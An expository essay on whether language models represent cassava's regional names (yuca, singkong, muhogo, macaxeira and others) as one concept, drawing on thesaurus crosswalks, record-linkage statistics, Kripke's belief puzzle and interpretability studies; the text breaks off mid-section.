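# Whether language models hold one concept for a thing with many regional names

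## The question and the background it needs

Cassava (*Manihot esculenta*) is a woody shrub from tropical America that farmers across the tropics grow for its starchy roots. GBIF's *Manihot esculenta Crantz*, a page in an international biodiversity database, has 126 entries for its common names. EPPO's *Manihot esculenta*, an entry in a plant-protection database, lists both cassava and manioc as English names, and manioc is also French. *Sorting Manihot names*, from the Multilingual Multiscript Plant Name Database, gives yuca for Spanish in much of Latin America, mandioca for Spanish in Paraguay, and mandioca, macaxeira and aipim for Brazil. For Indonesia, PlantUse's *Manihot esculenta (PROSEA)* lists singkong, ubi kayu and ketela pohon. The Swahili word is muhogo, often spelled mhogo. Infonet-Biovision, an agricultural information site, records mhogo in Tanzania and muhogo in Rutooro, a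 language of Uganda. According to the linguist Thilo Schadeberg's dictionary entry *muhogo*, Swahili speakers probably borrowed the word from Portuguese mandioca between 1500 and 1700.

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In that collection, "cassava" appears in English recipes and crop reports, "singkong" mostly in Indonesian text and "macaxeira" mostly in Brazilian text. Some of the writing, such as encyclopedia articles and dictionaries, states that these words name one plant, but most of it does not. The model may hold one concept, meaning a single internal representation of the plant that it uses whichever name appears, or it may hold several, each learned from a different body of text.

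The answer matters in practice because cassava can poison people. According to PlantUse, the inner part of the fresh root can release 10 to 490 milligrams of hydrogen cyanide per kilogram, and people should take in no more than 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day. At the top of that range, a 60-kilogram adult would reach the limit with about 120 grams of root. Boiling does not always make the root safe. A model that warns users about cassava should also warn users who write singkong. If the model holds one concept for both names, it may apply what it learned under one name when a user writes the other.

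### Rare languages and rare words

Models learn mostly from web text, and languages have very unequal shares of the web. In mid-August 2026, English accounted for 49.5% of websites and Spanish, in second place, for 6.0%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). The *state of multilingualism* from the language observatory OBDILCI, which uses a different method, puts English at only about 20% of web pages, with Chinese just behind. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is more relevant to language models because developers take much of their training text from it. English accounts for 42.1% of its pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) drew 100,000 text samples from each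 of several downloadable models and found a strong bias toward English.

A low-resource language is one with little text or few tools available for training models. The number of speakers is a poor guide to which languages are low-resource. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual ability, puts Tagalog at 0.010% of Common Crawl and Indonesian at 1.10%, over a hundred times as much. Tagalog's share is so small largely because Filipinos do so much of their writing online in English. The available text can also cover a narrow range of subjects. *FineWeb2* (2025) is a training collection that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of these, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. Bible translators rarely need a word for cassava, an American root crop, so a model could be trained on a fair amount of text in such a language and hardly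 ever encounter that word.

Low-resource vocabulary consists of words that are rare in training text, whether they belong to a small language or are local words of a large one. Spanish and German have plenty of text, but a word used only in one part of Chile or Bavaria can be as rare as a word of a small language.

*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) measures how well models know regional Spanish vocabulary. The test draws on a database in which linguists marked the words that people in each country mainly use for 934 items. The median item has eight competing words, and one has 114. In the multiple-choice version, a model reads a description, such as a vehicle for transporting people, and picks the words that someone from a given country would use. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better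 than chance. Spain averaged 0.380 across ten models. Chile came last for every model, scoring between 0.125 and 0.152, even though it has the fourth-largest amount of online text among the 21 countries. Equatorial Guinea, which has the least text but a vocabulary close to Spain's, came third.

So plenty of text from a country does not guarantee that a model knows the country's own words. This conclusion is tentative because most of the ten models were small, and Kawasaki acknowledges that quirks in the database's labels may explain part of the gap. The test also measures whether a model knows who uses a word, not whether it knows that two words name the same thing.

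A German study comes closer to that second question, although it deals with variant spellings and not with different regional words. Bavarian has no standard spelling, and in *Make Every Letter Count* (2025), Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues found an average of 2.6 Bavarian spellings for each German word they could match. German *zweisprachig* ("bilingual") turns up as *zwaasprochig*, *zwaspråchig* and *zwoasprochig*. They asked nine models whether a Bavarian form was a translation of a German word, an inflected form of it or unrelated. Lookalikes made this harder. For example, *dozwischn* means "in between", like German *dazwischen*, but *dawischn* means "to catch". The best model scored 0.567 out of 1, where answering "unrelated" every time would have scored 0.300. The models had most trouble telling translations from inflected forms. A model can make that mistake and still recognise the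 word, so the score probably understates what the models knew. Still, in *Resource-Lean Lexicon Induction for German Dialects* (2026), a statistical model that needs few resources beat Mistral-123b, the top scorer in the Bavarian test, at matching dialect words to standard ones.

### From a name to a hidden state

A word's rarity matters before the model itself does anything. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Every token comes from a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Many developers build the list by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the list, and repeats until the list is full. The pieces of a common word are eventually joined into one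 token. A word that hardly occurs in the sample never gets its own entry, so the tokenizer builds it from shorter pieces.

A tokenizer might keep "house" whole but split "macaxeira" into "mac", "ax" and "eira" (the split varies between tokenizers). Those pieces mean little by themselves, since "mac" also begins "machine" and "macaroni". Changing one vowel can make a word split quite differently. Litschko and colleagues count tokenization among the difficulties of dialect text.

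The model then swaps each token for a list of numbers, which in a large model is thousands of numbers long. This list is the token's hidden state. It passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer does two things to it. An operation called attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network then processes each position separately. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

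new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + network output

In most chat models, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "macaxeira", the hidden state at "mac" doesn't yet have enough information to identify the word, and only the one at the last token, "eira", can represent the whole name. Researchers therefore usually take the hidden state at a name's last token or average the hidden states over all its tokens.

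Roughly speaking, early layers combine pieces into words, middle layers represent what the words mean in context, and late layers determine the next token, including its language. Two names might therefore have very different hidden states at layer 2, similar ones at layer 20, and different ones again at the end. Their hidden states also depend on the surrounding sentence. Any claim that a model represents "cassava" and "singkong" similarly needs to specify the layer and be based on a pair of matched sentences.

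Researchers have a handful of tools for making such comparisons. Since a hidden state is a list of numbers, it is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space along which some property increases, such as how formal a text is. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two hidden states *a* and *b* point the same way:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

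Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A researcher can learn very little from a single value, because even unrelated words in the same model can score well above 0. It is more useful to compare values, for example to see whether "cassava" is closer to "singkong" than to "taro", another starchy root.

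A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states, such as whether a word names a food. If the probe works, the hidden states contain that information, though the model may never use it. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the hidden states. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another and see what changes in the output. Steering means adding or removing a direction while the model runs to change its behaviour. In the simplest form, a hidden state *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength.

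A second network can learn to break a language model's hidden state down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is called a sparse feature. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a feature that is active for "cassava", "yuca" and "muhogo" and little else would be a candidate for a cassava concept.

### What "one concept" could mean

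Each of these tools tests something slightly different, and the claim that a model has one concept of cassava could mean at least five things.

1. The names' hidden states lie close together. At some layer, "cassava" is more similar to "singkong" than to the names of other root crops.
2. A probe reads the same thing from each name. A classifier that learned to pick out cassava from English text also picks it out when the model reads "muhogo".
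3. One name can replace another without changing the output. A researcher copies the hidden state of "yuca" over that of "manioc", and the model carries on as before.
4. The names reach the same facts. The model gives the same answer about where the plant comes from, or what poison is in it, for "mandioca" as for "cassava".
5. The names produce the same behaviour. The model gives the same warning, or refuses the same request, whichever name the user types.

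A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. "Cassava" and "taro" may lie close together because both are starchy roots, so closeness can reflect only a shared category. A probe for root crops has the same weakness. Replacement is a stricter test, but how strict it is depends on the sentence. After "she peeled and boiled the", most of what follows would suit a potato just as well.

Matching behaviour is even weaker evidence of a shared concept. A model could learn the cyanide warning twice, once from English text and once from Indonesian, and give it correctly under both names without the names sharing a concept. This would show only if someone changed the fact under one name and checked whether it also changed under the other. Two names can also share a concept while the model behaves differently under each, because something in its later layers depends on the language of the conversation.

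It is also not always obvious which names belong together. Thesaurus editors separate exact matches from close ones, and some botanists put sweet and bitter cassava in different species. According to the Multilingual Multiscript Plant Name Database, several names on its cassava list also refer to sago, a starch from certain palms. A model that took every use of those names to mean cassava would make a false merge, treating the names of two things as names of one.

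### Pierre's two cities

The opposite mistake is a false split, which treats two names of one thing as names of two things. Competent human speakers make it too. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979), which *Puzzling Pierre* quotes at length. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears about a famous city called Londres, and comes to believe that "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from the people around him without translating from French, and decides that "London is not pretty". He still accepts the French sentence because he assumes that Londres and London are different cities.

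Kripke himself asked what Pierre believes. The lecture handout *HO Kripkes puzzle about belief* sets out two principles that lead to the puzzle. The disquotation principle holds that a speaker who sincerely agrees to a sentence believes what it expresses. The translation principle holds that a true sentence stays true when translated into another language. Together they imply that Pierre believes London is pretty, but the English sentence he agrees to implies that he believes it is not. Pierre lacks a piece of information that he cannot work out by thinking, so his reasoning is not at fault. The philosopher David Lewis thought the case refuted one simple analysis of sentences about belief.

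Kripke stipulates that Pierre knows as much English, and as much about the local geography, as his neighbours do. An examiner who tested him only in English or only in French would find nothing wrong. The split shows only when someone compares his answers under the two names. Similarly, a language model that answers well about "cassava" in English and about "singkong" in Indonesian could have failed to connect the two names, and separate tests in the two languages would not reveal it. Unlike Pierre, who has either made the connection or not, a model might connect two names for some questions and not for others.

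There are three main positions on how models handle this. On the shared view, a model holds one concept for a thing and ties every language's names to it. On the separate view, it holds one concept per language, and these can conflict, as Pierre's beliefs about London do. On the graded view, names share less of a concept as they get rarer, so "cassava" and "manioc" might share almost all of it, while a local name that people seldom write down shares little with either.

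## How thesaurus editors and record matchers decide that two names mean one thing

Choosing between the shared, separate and graded views requires a standard for when two names should count as names for one thing. Librarians and statisticians worked on that problem long before language models. Thesaurus editors rely mostly on definitions to decide whether entries in two vocabularies mean the same thing, and they record the answers in a crosswalk, a table that links the vocabularies. Record matchers do entity resolution, which means deciding, mostly from probabilities, whether records or mentions refer to the same thing, such as two hospital files on one patient. Both groups have had to decide how to handle names that match imperfectly.

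### Exact and close matches

Libraries index documents with thesauri so that a search for one name also finds documents that use another. AGROVOC is the agricultural thesaurus of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). According to FAO's *July 2025* (2025), it had 41,447 concepts and 1,219,844 terms in up to 42 languages, or about 29 terms per concept. Editors attach these terms to each concept's identifier, which belongs to no language. For example, Caracciolo, Morshed and colleagues show in *Thesaurus Maintenance, Alignment and Publication as Linked Data* (2012) that "maize" and "corn" are both English names for concept 12332. This design gives AGROVOC the structure that the shared view attributes to language models.

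Other institutions keep their own thesauri, and someone has to work out which entries correspond. Many publish them in SKOS (Simple Knowledge Organization System), a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *SKOS Reference* defines five relations between concepts in different vocabularies. The examples below come from *Applying ISO25964 to thesaurus mapping and other forms of linkage* by Dextre Clarke (2014), convenor of a working group on a related standard.

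| Relation | What it states | Example | Carries along a chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The concepts are interchangeable in a wide range of searches | Aubergines, egg-plants | Yes |
| Close match | The concepts are interchangeable in some searches | Horticulture, gardening | No |
| Broad match | The second concept is wider | Streets, roads | No |
| Narrow match | The second concept is narrower | Roads, streets | No |
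| Related match | The concepts have some other connection | E-learning, distance education | No |

An exact match indicates high confidence that people can swap two concepts when they search for documents, but it doesn't mean the concepts are identical. A related web standard has a stronger relation, "same as", which means that two entries are the same thing. W3C advises against using it for most thesaurus work. In W3C's example, an editor applies "same as" to "love" in one vocabulary and "adoration" in another. The merged entry then has two preferred English names, but SKOS allows only one per language.

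The last column of the table matters most for a plant with dozens of names. A relation is transitive if, whenever A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. Exact match is transitive. W3C did not make close match transitive because it wanted to avoid "compound errors", the small differences that add up across a chain of near-matches. Horticulture is close to gardening, and gardening may be close to landscaping, but a fruit grower who searches for horticulture doesn't want articles about landscaping.

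Chains also fail when a word in the middle has two meanings. *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports a case from PanLex, a large translation database. PanLex had no direct translation of "bird" into Chorote Iyowujwa, a South American language, so it went through Gimi, a language of Papua New Guinea. The Gimi word *nimi* means both "bird" and "louse", and the resulting Chorote word means only "louse".

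Exact matches chain and work in both directions, so one mistake can spread a long way. Suppose seven vocabularies have linked their entries for cassava as exact matches, and six have done the same for taro. If an editor adds one wrong exact match between the two groups, software that follows the SKOS rules will end up with 42 wrong matches, including the original. But if singkong is an exact match for cassava, and cassava has a broad match to root crops, the rules do not imply that singkong also has a broad match to root crops. Someone has to state that separately.

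ISO's standard 25964-2 (2013), which remains current after a review in 2023, covers similar material. Its main addition is compound equivalence, where one entry corresponds to a combination of others. Dextre Clarke gives two kinds, neither of which SKOS can express. In the first, "women executives" corresponds to whatever falls under both "women" and "executives". In the second, "inland waterways" corresponds to everything under either "rivers" or "canals".

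The Brazilian herb mixture *cheiro verde* ("green smell") varies by region. In most of the south and centre it is parsley and chives. In the Northeast coriander replaces the parsley, and in the North the mixture is coriander, chives and fitweed. In *Exploring a Large Language Model for Transforming Taxonomic Data into OWL*, Soares, Saraiva and colleagues (2025) defined *cheiro verde* in their database of Brazilian farm products as any one of these three combinations. They add that each combination should ideally be tied to its region.

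ISO also describes a hub structure, in which editors link every vocabulary to one central vocabulary instead of to all the others. With ten vocabularies, one of them the hub, they need nine crosswalks instead of 45. But they can then compare two of the outer vocabularies only through the hub, so they lose any distinction the hub doesn't make.

### How AGROVOC got its matches

Caracciolo and colleagues linked AGROVOC to ten other vocabularies through about 21,400 matches, all of them exact. More than 60% were with the US National Agricultural Library's thesaurus. For each vocabulary, a program compared the spelling of its preferred names with AGROVOC's in one shared language, which was English in nine cases and French in the tenth. An expert then checked the program's suggestions in a spreadsheet.

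The method suits the team's aim of putting accuracy ahead of completeness. The expert could reject the program's bad suggestions but never saw the pairs it missed. If one thesaurus prefers "cassava" and another prefers "manioc", the spellings have too little in common for the program to propose a match. The procedure therefore guards well against false merges but poorly against false splits, and it will miss the most matches among regional names.

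Caracciolo and colleagues also relied on the idea that a word tends to have one sense within a subject area, so similar names in two agricultural vocabularies should mean the same thing. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it fails for "pepper", which can mean either black pepper or capsicum, both of which are crops.

### Pimenta, mandioca and macaxeira

English speakers say "pepper" for the dried fruit of *Piper nigrum*, a vine from India, and also for chillies and sweet peppers, which belong to the genus *Capsicum*, in a different botanical order. In Brazil, *pimenta* alone usually means a *Capsicum* fruit, and black pepper is *pimenta-do-reino*. Soares and colleagues found that AGROVOC and Agrotermos, a Brazilian agricultural vocabulary, both translated *pimenta* as "pepper" and tied it to *Piper nigrum*. Both also matched English "chili pepper" to *condimento picante*, "spicy condiment",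 a much wider category. On Wikipedia, a reader who switched to English from the Portuguese article on *pimenta*, which was about *Capsicum*, landed on black pepper.

The sources that agree may not have reached their conclusion independently. Agrotermos supplies Brazilian terms to AGROVOC and takes concepts from it, so a single mistake could easily have ended up in both. The mapping is also less wrong than it seems to Brazilians, because in Portugal *pimenta* usually means black pepper. Soares and colleagues solved the problem for their own database by creating two entries, one for pepper with *Piper nigrum* as its only species and one for chili pepper with *Capsicum*. In SKOS, an editor could mark *pimenta-do-reino* as an exact match for black pepper and the Brazilian sense of *pimenta* as a close match for chili pepper.

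Cassava is difficult because all its names belong to one species. In much of northern and northeastern Brazil, people call the sweet kind *macaxeira* and keep *mandioca* for the bitter kind, which contains more cyanide. They usually grate, press and toast the bitter kind into flour. In Rio de Janeiro the sweet kind is *aipim*. In São Paulo, shoppers buy sweet roots under the name *mandioca*, and the bitter plant is *mandioca-brava*, roughly "fierce mandioca".

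An entry that lists all of these as names for *Manihot esculenta* is botanically correct, but it omits the distinction between bitter and sweet plants, which cooks need. Nineteenth-century botanists called the bitter plant *Manihot utilissima* and the sweet one *Manihot aipi*. Most botanists now treat both as old names for *Manihot esculenta*.

Northern usage is easy enough to record. An editor can link *macaxeira* and *mandioca* each to cassava with a broad match, or use ISO's compound type to state that cassava corresponds to everything under either name. Neither solution works for São Paulo, where *mandioca* has a different meaning and would need a second entry. A crosswalk also has to draw a line between sweet and bitter plants, even though cyanide content varies continuously and rises in dry conditions.

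### Where languages draw different lines

Sweet and bitter cassava are separate things whatever a language calls them, but in other cases languages group things differently. Swahili *tumbo* covers both "belly" and "womb", and Yoruba *irun* covers both "hair" and "wool". None of these English words has an exact match. "Belly" and "womb" each have a broad match to *tumbo*, but this does not make them matches for each other.

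Liu and colleagues measured how common such differences are, using Bible translations in 1,335 languages. They start from an English concept such as "bird", find the strings in the other language that occur most reliably in the verses where birds appear, and then look for the English words that go with those strings. The two languages line up on a concept if this search leads back to that concept alone, but not if, for example, "hair" leads to both "hair" and "wool".

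A linguist checked the results for "bird" in 1,331 languages by hand. In 687 of them, or 52%, the match was one to one. In another 579, the strings also turned up in verses about something closely related, such as doves or flying. In 54 languages, the string had an unrelated second meaning. Adioukrou, a language of Ivory Coast, has one string for "bird" and "hit". The method failed in the remaining 11.

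These figures depend on one book and on English as the starting point, so they are weak evidence of how the other languages would line up with one another. They also concern words, and speakers can think of a womb without having a single word for it. Swahili speakers, for example, can say *tumbo la uzazi*, "belly of childbirth". Still, if a concept as ordinary as "bird" lines up neatly in only about half of languages, editors can't expect every word to have an exact match. Plant names should match more often than most vocabulary, because Liu and colleagues also found that words for things people can see and touch line up more often than abstract ones.

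Critics argue that multilingual databases make the problem worse by using English as the hub. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) uses rice as an example. Swahili and Japanese both have separate words for raw and cooked rice. A database that connects the two languages through the English word "rice" links all of these words, so a Swahili word for raw rice can be translated as a Japanese word for cooked rice.

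To measure the effect, they also recorded how nine languages express 32 concepts from subjects where languages are known to differ, such as family and food. Then they calculated what share of the correct links each database could represent if it were complete. Open Multilingual Wordnet, whose concepts are the meanings of English words, could represent 68% of the links for English and 49–51% for Asian languages. IndoWordNet, built around Hindi, did best on Indian languages, at 75–76%. A later version of Open Multilingual Wordnet, whose hub of shared concepts is not tied to any language, reached 86–92%.

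Bella and colleagues chose difficult subjects, so the gaps would probably be smaller for everyday words. The comparison between databases is more informative than the percentages, because each of the first two favours the language at its centre. Their own database, the Universal Knowledge Core, allows for concepts that exist in only some languages and records where a language has no word for a concept. By their measure its structure has no bias, but they acknowledge that its contents still reflect an English-speaking view of the world, because they started from an English database.

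AGROVOC's concepts are not tied to English words in this way, but people still have to decide which concepts to include. In 2019 its editors planned a task force on regional differences in terms, according to FAO's *AGROVOC in 2019*. In September 2026 FAO was asking researchers which African languages to add first.

### Weighing the evidence for a match

Record matchers often have millions of pairs to judge and can't ask an editor about each one. Most of them build on a method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics bureau, published in 1969. A program compares two records field by field, and each field has two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the probability that the field agrees when the records refer to the same thing. The second, *u*, is the probability that it agrees when they refer to different things. The field then contributes a weight:

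weight if the field agrees = log₂(*m* / *u*)

weight if the field differs = log₂((1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*))

The program adds up the weights. Because the logarithm is to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the records match. Here are some invented but plausible values for records about crops:

| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific name | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
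| Part that people eat | 0.90 | 0.10 | +3.2 | −3.2 |
| Spelling of the common name | 0.20 | 0.05 | +2.0 | −0.25 |

Suppose a program has a record for cassava and must find its counterpart in a Swahili list of 1,000 crops, exactly one of which is right. Before any comparison, the odds that the entry *muhogo* is the match are 1 to 999. Its scientific name agrees, which multiplies the odds by 950, and its spelling differs, which multiplies them by 0.84. The odds are now about 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%. The probability is still below half because a *u* of 0.001 means that about one of the 999 wrong entries will have the same scientific name through some error. If both records also give the root as the edible part, the probability rises to 88%.

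The difference in spelling is very weak evidence that the records describe different things. Regional names for one thing often look nothing alike, as with *muhogo*, *singkong* and *yuca*, so a mismatch is likely whether or not the records belong together. A match in spelling is somewhat stronger evidence, but it only multiplies the odds that the records belong together by four, because similar names can refer to different things. *Yuca* is cassava, for example, while *yucca* is an unrelated garden plant from American deserts.

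The scientific name is much better evidence, though it has weaknesses. Botanists and zoologists keep revising names, and a program that compares them letter by letter will count an old name as a mismatch. Five of the 14 animal names that Soares and colleagues looked up were outdated. In Agrotermos, the preferred name for one fish was *Prochilodus cearensis*, but GBIF, the biodiversity database, lists it as *Prochilodus brevis*. In a collection like that, *m* would be well below 0.95 unless someone first updated the names. The scientific name also can't distinguish sweet cassava from bitter cassava, because it is the same for both.

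Adding the weights also assumes that the fields are independent of each other, both among records that match and among records that don't. If two fields come from the same source, the program counts one piece of evidence twice. Anyone who treated AGROVOC and Agrotermos as independent evidence about *pimenta* would make the same mistake.

For the same reason, a single cosine similarity between two hidden states is weak evidence that two names mean the same thing. Suppose every pair of true synonyms passed some similarity threshold, but so did half of all pairs of different root crops. Then *m* would be 1 and *u* would be 0.5, and passing the threshold would add only one point. A researcher who reports only the similarity of synonyms has estimated *m* but not *u*, which requires also testing pairs such as "cassava" and "taro".

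### Counting splits and merges

Language models make both false merges and false splits when people ask them to sort names. When Soares and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check the spelling of some plant names from memory, its answer included an unrequested claim that *Euterpe edulis* was another name for *Euterpe oleracea*. This was a false merge, because they are two species of palm. DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 both made a false split by failing to identify the outdated fish name *Prochilodus scrofa* as a synonym. All three models are now old, and the test covered only a few scientific names. These errors also don't show whether the models held one concept or two internally.

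Record matchers measure such errors over a whole collection by looking at clusters, the groups of mentions that a program treats as one thing. Purity is the share of a cluster's mentions that refer to the thing mentioned most often in it. Inverse purity is the share of a thing's mentions that fall in the cluster containing the most of them. False merges lower purity, and false splits lower inverse purity.

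Take a cluster of five mentions, four of them about cassava and one about taro, in a collection with six cassava mentions altogether. Its purity is 4/5, or 0.80. Its inverse purity for cassava is 4/6, or 0.67. Researchers often combine the two into a single score, F1:

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

Here that gives 0.73.

To calculate purity for the whole collection, they add up the largest group in each cluster and divide by the number of mentions. For inverse purity, they add up the largest group of each thing's mentions that share a cluster and divide by the same number. Suppose there are also four taro mentions, making ten in all, and the program puts the other two cassava mentions in a second cluster and the other three taro mentions in a third. Purity is (4 + 2 + 3)/10, or 0.90, inverse purity is (4 + 3)/10, or 0.70, and F1 is 0.79.

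A program that put all ten mentions in one cluster would have a purity of 0.60 and an inverse purity of 1, for an F1 of 0.75. That score is almost as good, even though the program does not separate cassava from taro at all. A program that gave every mention its own cluster would have a purity of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. F1 alone can therefore hide a serious failure, and researchers who compare names inside models face the same risk if they report only one overall score.

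### What the match is for

Fellegi and Sunter's method for matching records uses two thresholds instead of a single cutoff. The user decides what rates of false merges and false splits are acceptable, and these rates determine the thresholds. The program links pairs that score above the upper threshold, keeps pairs below the lower one apart, and sends the rest to a person. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen error rates, their rule leaves the fewest cases for people to review.

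Where nobody is available to review the doubtful pairs, the program needs one threshold, and the best choice depends on what each mistake costs. It should link two records when the probability of a match is greater than

cost of a false merge / (cost of a false merge + cost of a false split)

Whether to link the *muhogo* record, which has an 88% probability of being a match, depends on which error is worse for the user. A librarian collecting everything written about cassava may think missing a document is nine times worse than reading an irrelevant one. The threshold for linking is then 0.10, so the librarian should link the records. Someone compiling a table of safe cooking times, with the same information, might have the opposite priorities and a threshold of 0.90, and should keep the records apart until there is more evidence.

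Thesaurus editors make a similar choice when they pick a relation between two concepts, since SKOS defines exact and close matches by how well one concept can replace another in searches. *Macaxeira* and northern *mandioca* can share an entry in a table of crop exports but need separate entries in a cookbook.

Anyone who claims that a language model has the "same concept" for two names also needs to state the purpose and how far wrong merges and wrong splits can be tolerated. Treating *macaxeira* and *mandioca* as one does no harm when the question is where the plant comes from. If a user asks how to cook the root, merging them could be dangerous, because boiling that is enough for a sweet root may leave a bitter one poisonous. For "cassava" and "singkong", splitting is more dangerous than merging, because the cyanide warning may not carry over from one name to the other.

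## The case for one concept shared by all languages

Supporters of the shared view think that "singkong" in an Indonesian sentence and "cassava" in an English one put a model into much the same state partway through its layers. In their account, the early layers map a word from any language into a common space of meanings, the middle layers work in that space, and the late layers turn the result into words of the output language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, say that recent research suggests this picture. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls the middle stage "a shared abstract space where meanings exist".

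With a shared concept, a model would need only one mapping into the concept and one out of it for each language, instead of a separate mapping for every pair of languages. ISO describes a similar hub structure for thesauri.

### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

The most direct evidence comes from activation patching. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave word-translation prompts to Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. Each prompt had five examples, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new word and a blank for its translation. They scored an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct translation, including synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary.

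They then ran two prompts. In their example, the source prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the source prompt into the same place in the target run, one layer at a time, let the target run continue, and found that its answer depended on which layer they copied.

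| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "Book" in Italian |

These results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. Patches in the first 12 layers made no difference, so the last token's hidden state did not yet contain the output language or the concept. It contained the language from layer 12 and the concept from about layer 16, so a patch between those layers could change the language without changing the concept. This range was narrower in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B.

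Two hypotheses fit this pattern. The first is that the model represents concept and language independently, so it selects Italian as the output language, identifies the concept of a book, and combines the two. The second is that concept and language are entangled, so the model has a German concept of a book and a specific procedure for turning German concepts into Italian words.

To decide between the two hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated, and overwrote the hidden state there from a chosen layer onwards. The model then output "book" in Chinese, the one combination missing from the first experiment, as long as the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. Both hypotheses allow this result too. For the deciding test, the researchers ran source prompts for the same concept with the input word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian,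 and patched in the average of the five hidden states.

Suppose the first hypothesis is right and each hidden state is the sum of a concept part *c* and a language part *l*. The average over *k* languages is then

average = *c* + (*l*₁ + *l*₂ + … + *l*ₖ) / *k*

Averaging preserves the concept part and mixes only the language parts. If concept and language were entangled, there would be no common *c*, and the average would mix five different concepts. A procedure for translating French concepts into Chinese words should then work badly on that average.

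Averaging improved translation. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained to be multilingual. They suggest that averaging works like a majority vote, because a word in one language may point to the concept less clearly than its translations do. A control supports this explanation. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples did not improve translation, so the gain came from mixing languages.

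The main test has a weakness. Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the output language, so the average included the Chinese word for "book", which may have made the Chinese answer easier. To avoid this problem, a second test used only non-English words and asked for output in English. Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states from those words and patched them into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition. The definitions were about as close to BabelNet's as those the model gave when it saw the English word, or slightly closer.

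The averaging result is also compatible with partial entanglement between concepts and languages. If a model held a separate book-concept for each language but these lay close together, their average would be close to all of them and might still work. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that the two may be entangled in subtler ways than they tested. Other researchers have adopted their method, and *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses it to study how shared concepts emerge during training.

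### Features that several languages activate

Sparse features show in more detail what languages share inside a model. When Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. They triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between English, French and Chinese was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Sharing may therefore increase with model size, which would favour the view that concepts are shared in today's larger models. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts.

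One measure of sharing is intersection over union:

overlap = features active in both texts / features active in at least one of them

If an English sentence activates 60 features and its French translation activates 50, with 30 in common, they share 30 of 80 distinct features, an overlap of 0.375. Jermyn and Gurnee (*Circuits Updates*, September 2025) returned to this measure and noticed that it rises with the length of the text. The rise could have been an artefact, since stray features unrelated to meaning might dominate the score. Or the model might build up a fuller representation as it reads, so that translations match better later in the text.

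Anthropic found that the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs overlapped more than the first sentences did, though they were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Context seems to increase the overlap between texts with the same meaning and reduce it between other texts, as it should if the measure reflects meaning. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary findings that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

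Context complicates any test of regional names. In a long message about peeling, soaking and boiling roots, the hidden state at "muhogo" may resemble the one for "cassava" because the rest of the message identifies the plant. A five-word question provides much less context.

Sharing might also depend on one language dominating the training text. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, 2026). English made up 20% to 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest equally. The cross-layer transcoder in the title is a second network that breaks a model's processing down into sparse features and tracks how they affect later layers.

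They gave each feature a multilingual score. If *p* is the share of a feature's active passages that are in a given language, the score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

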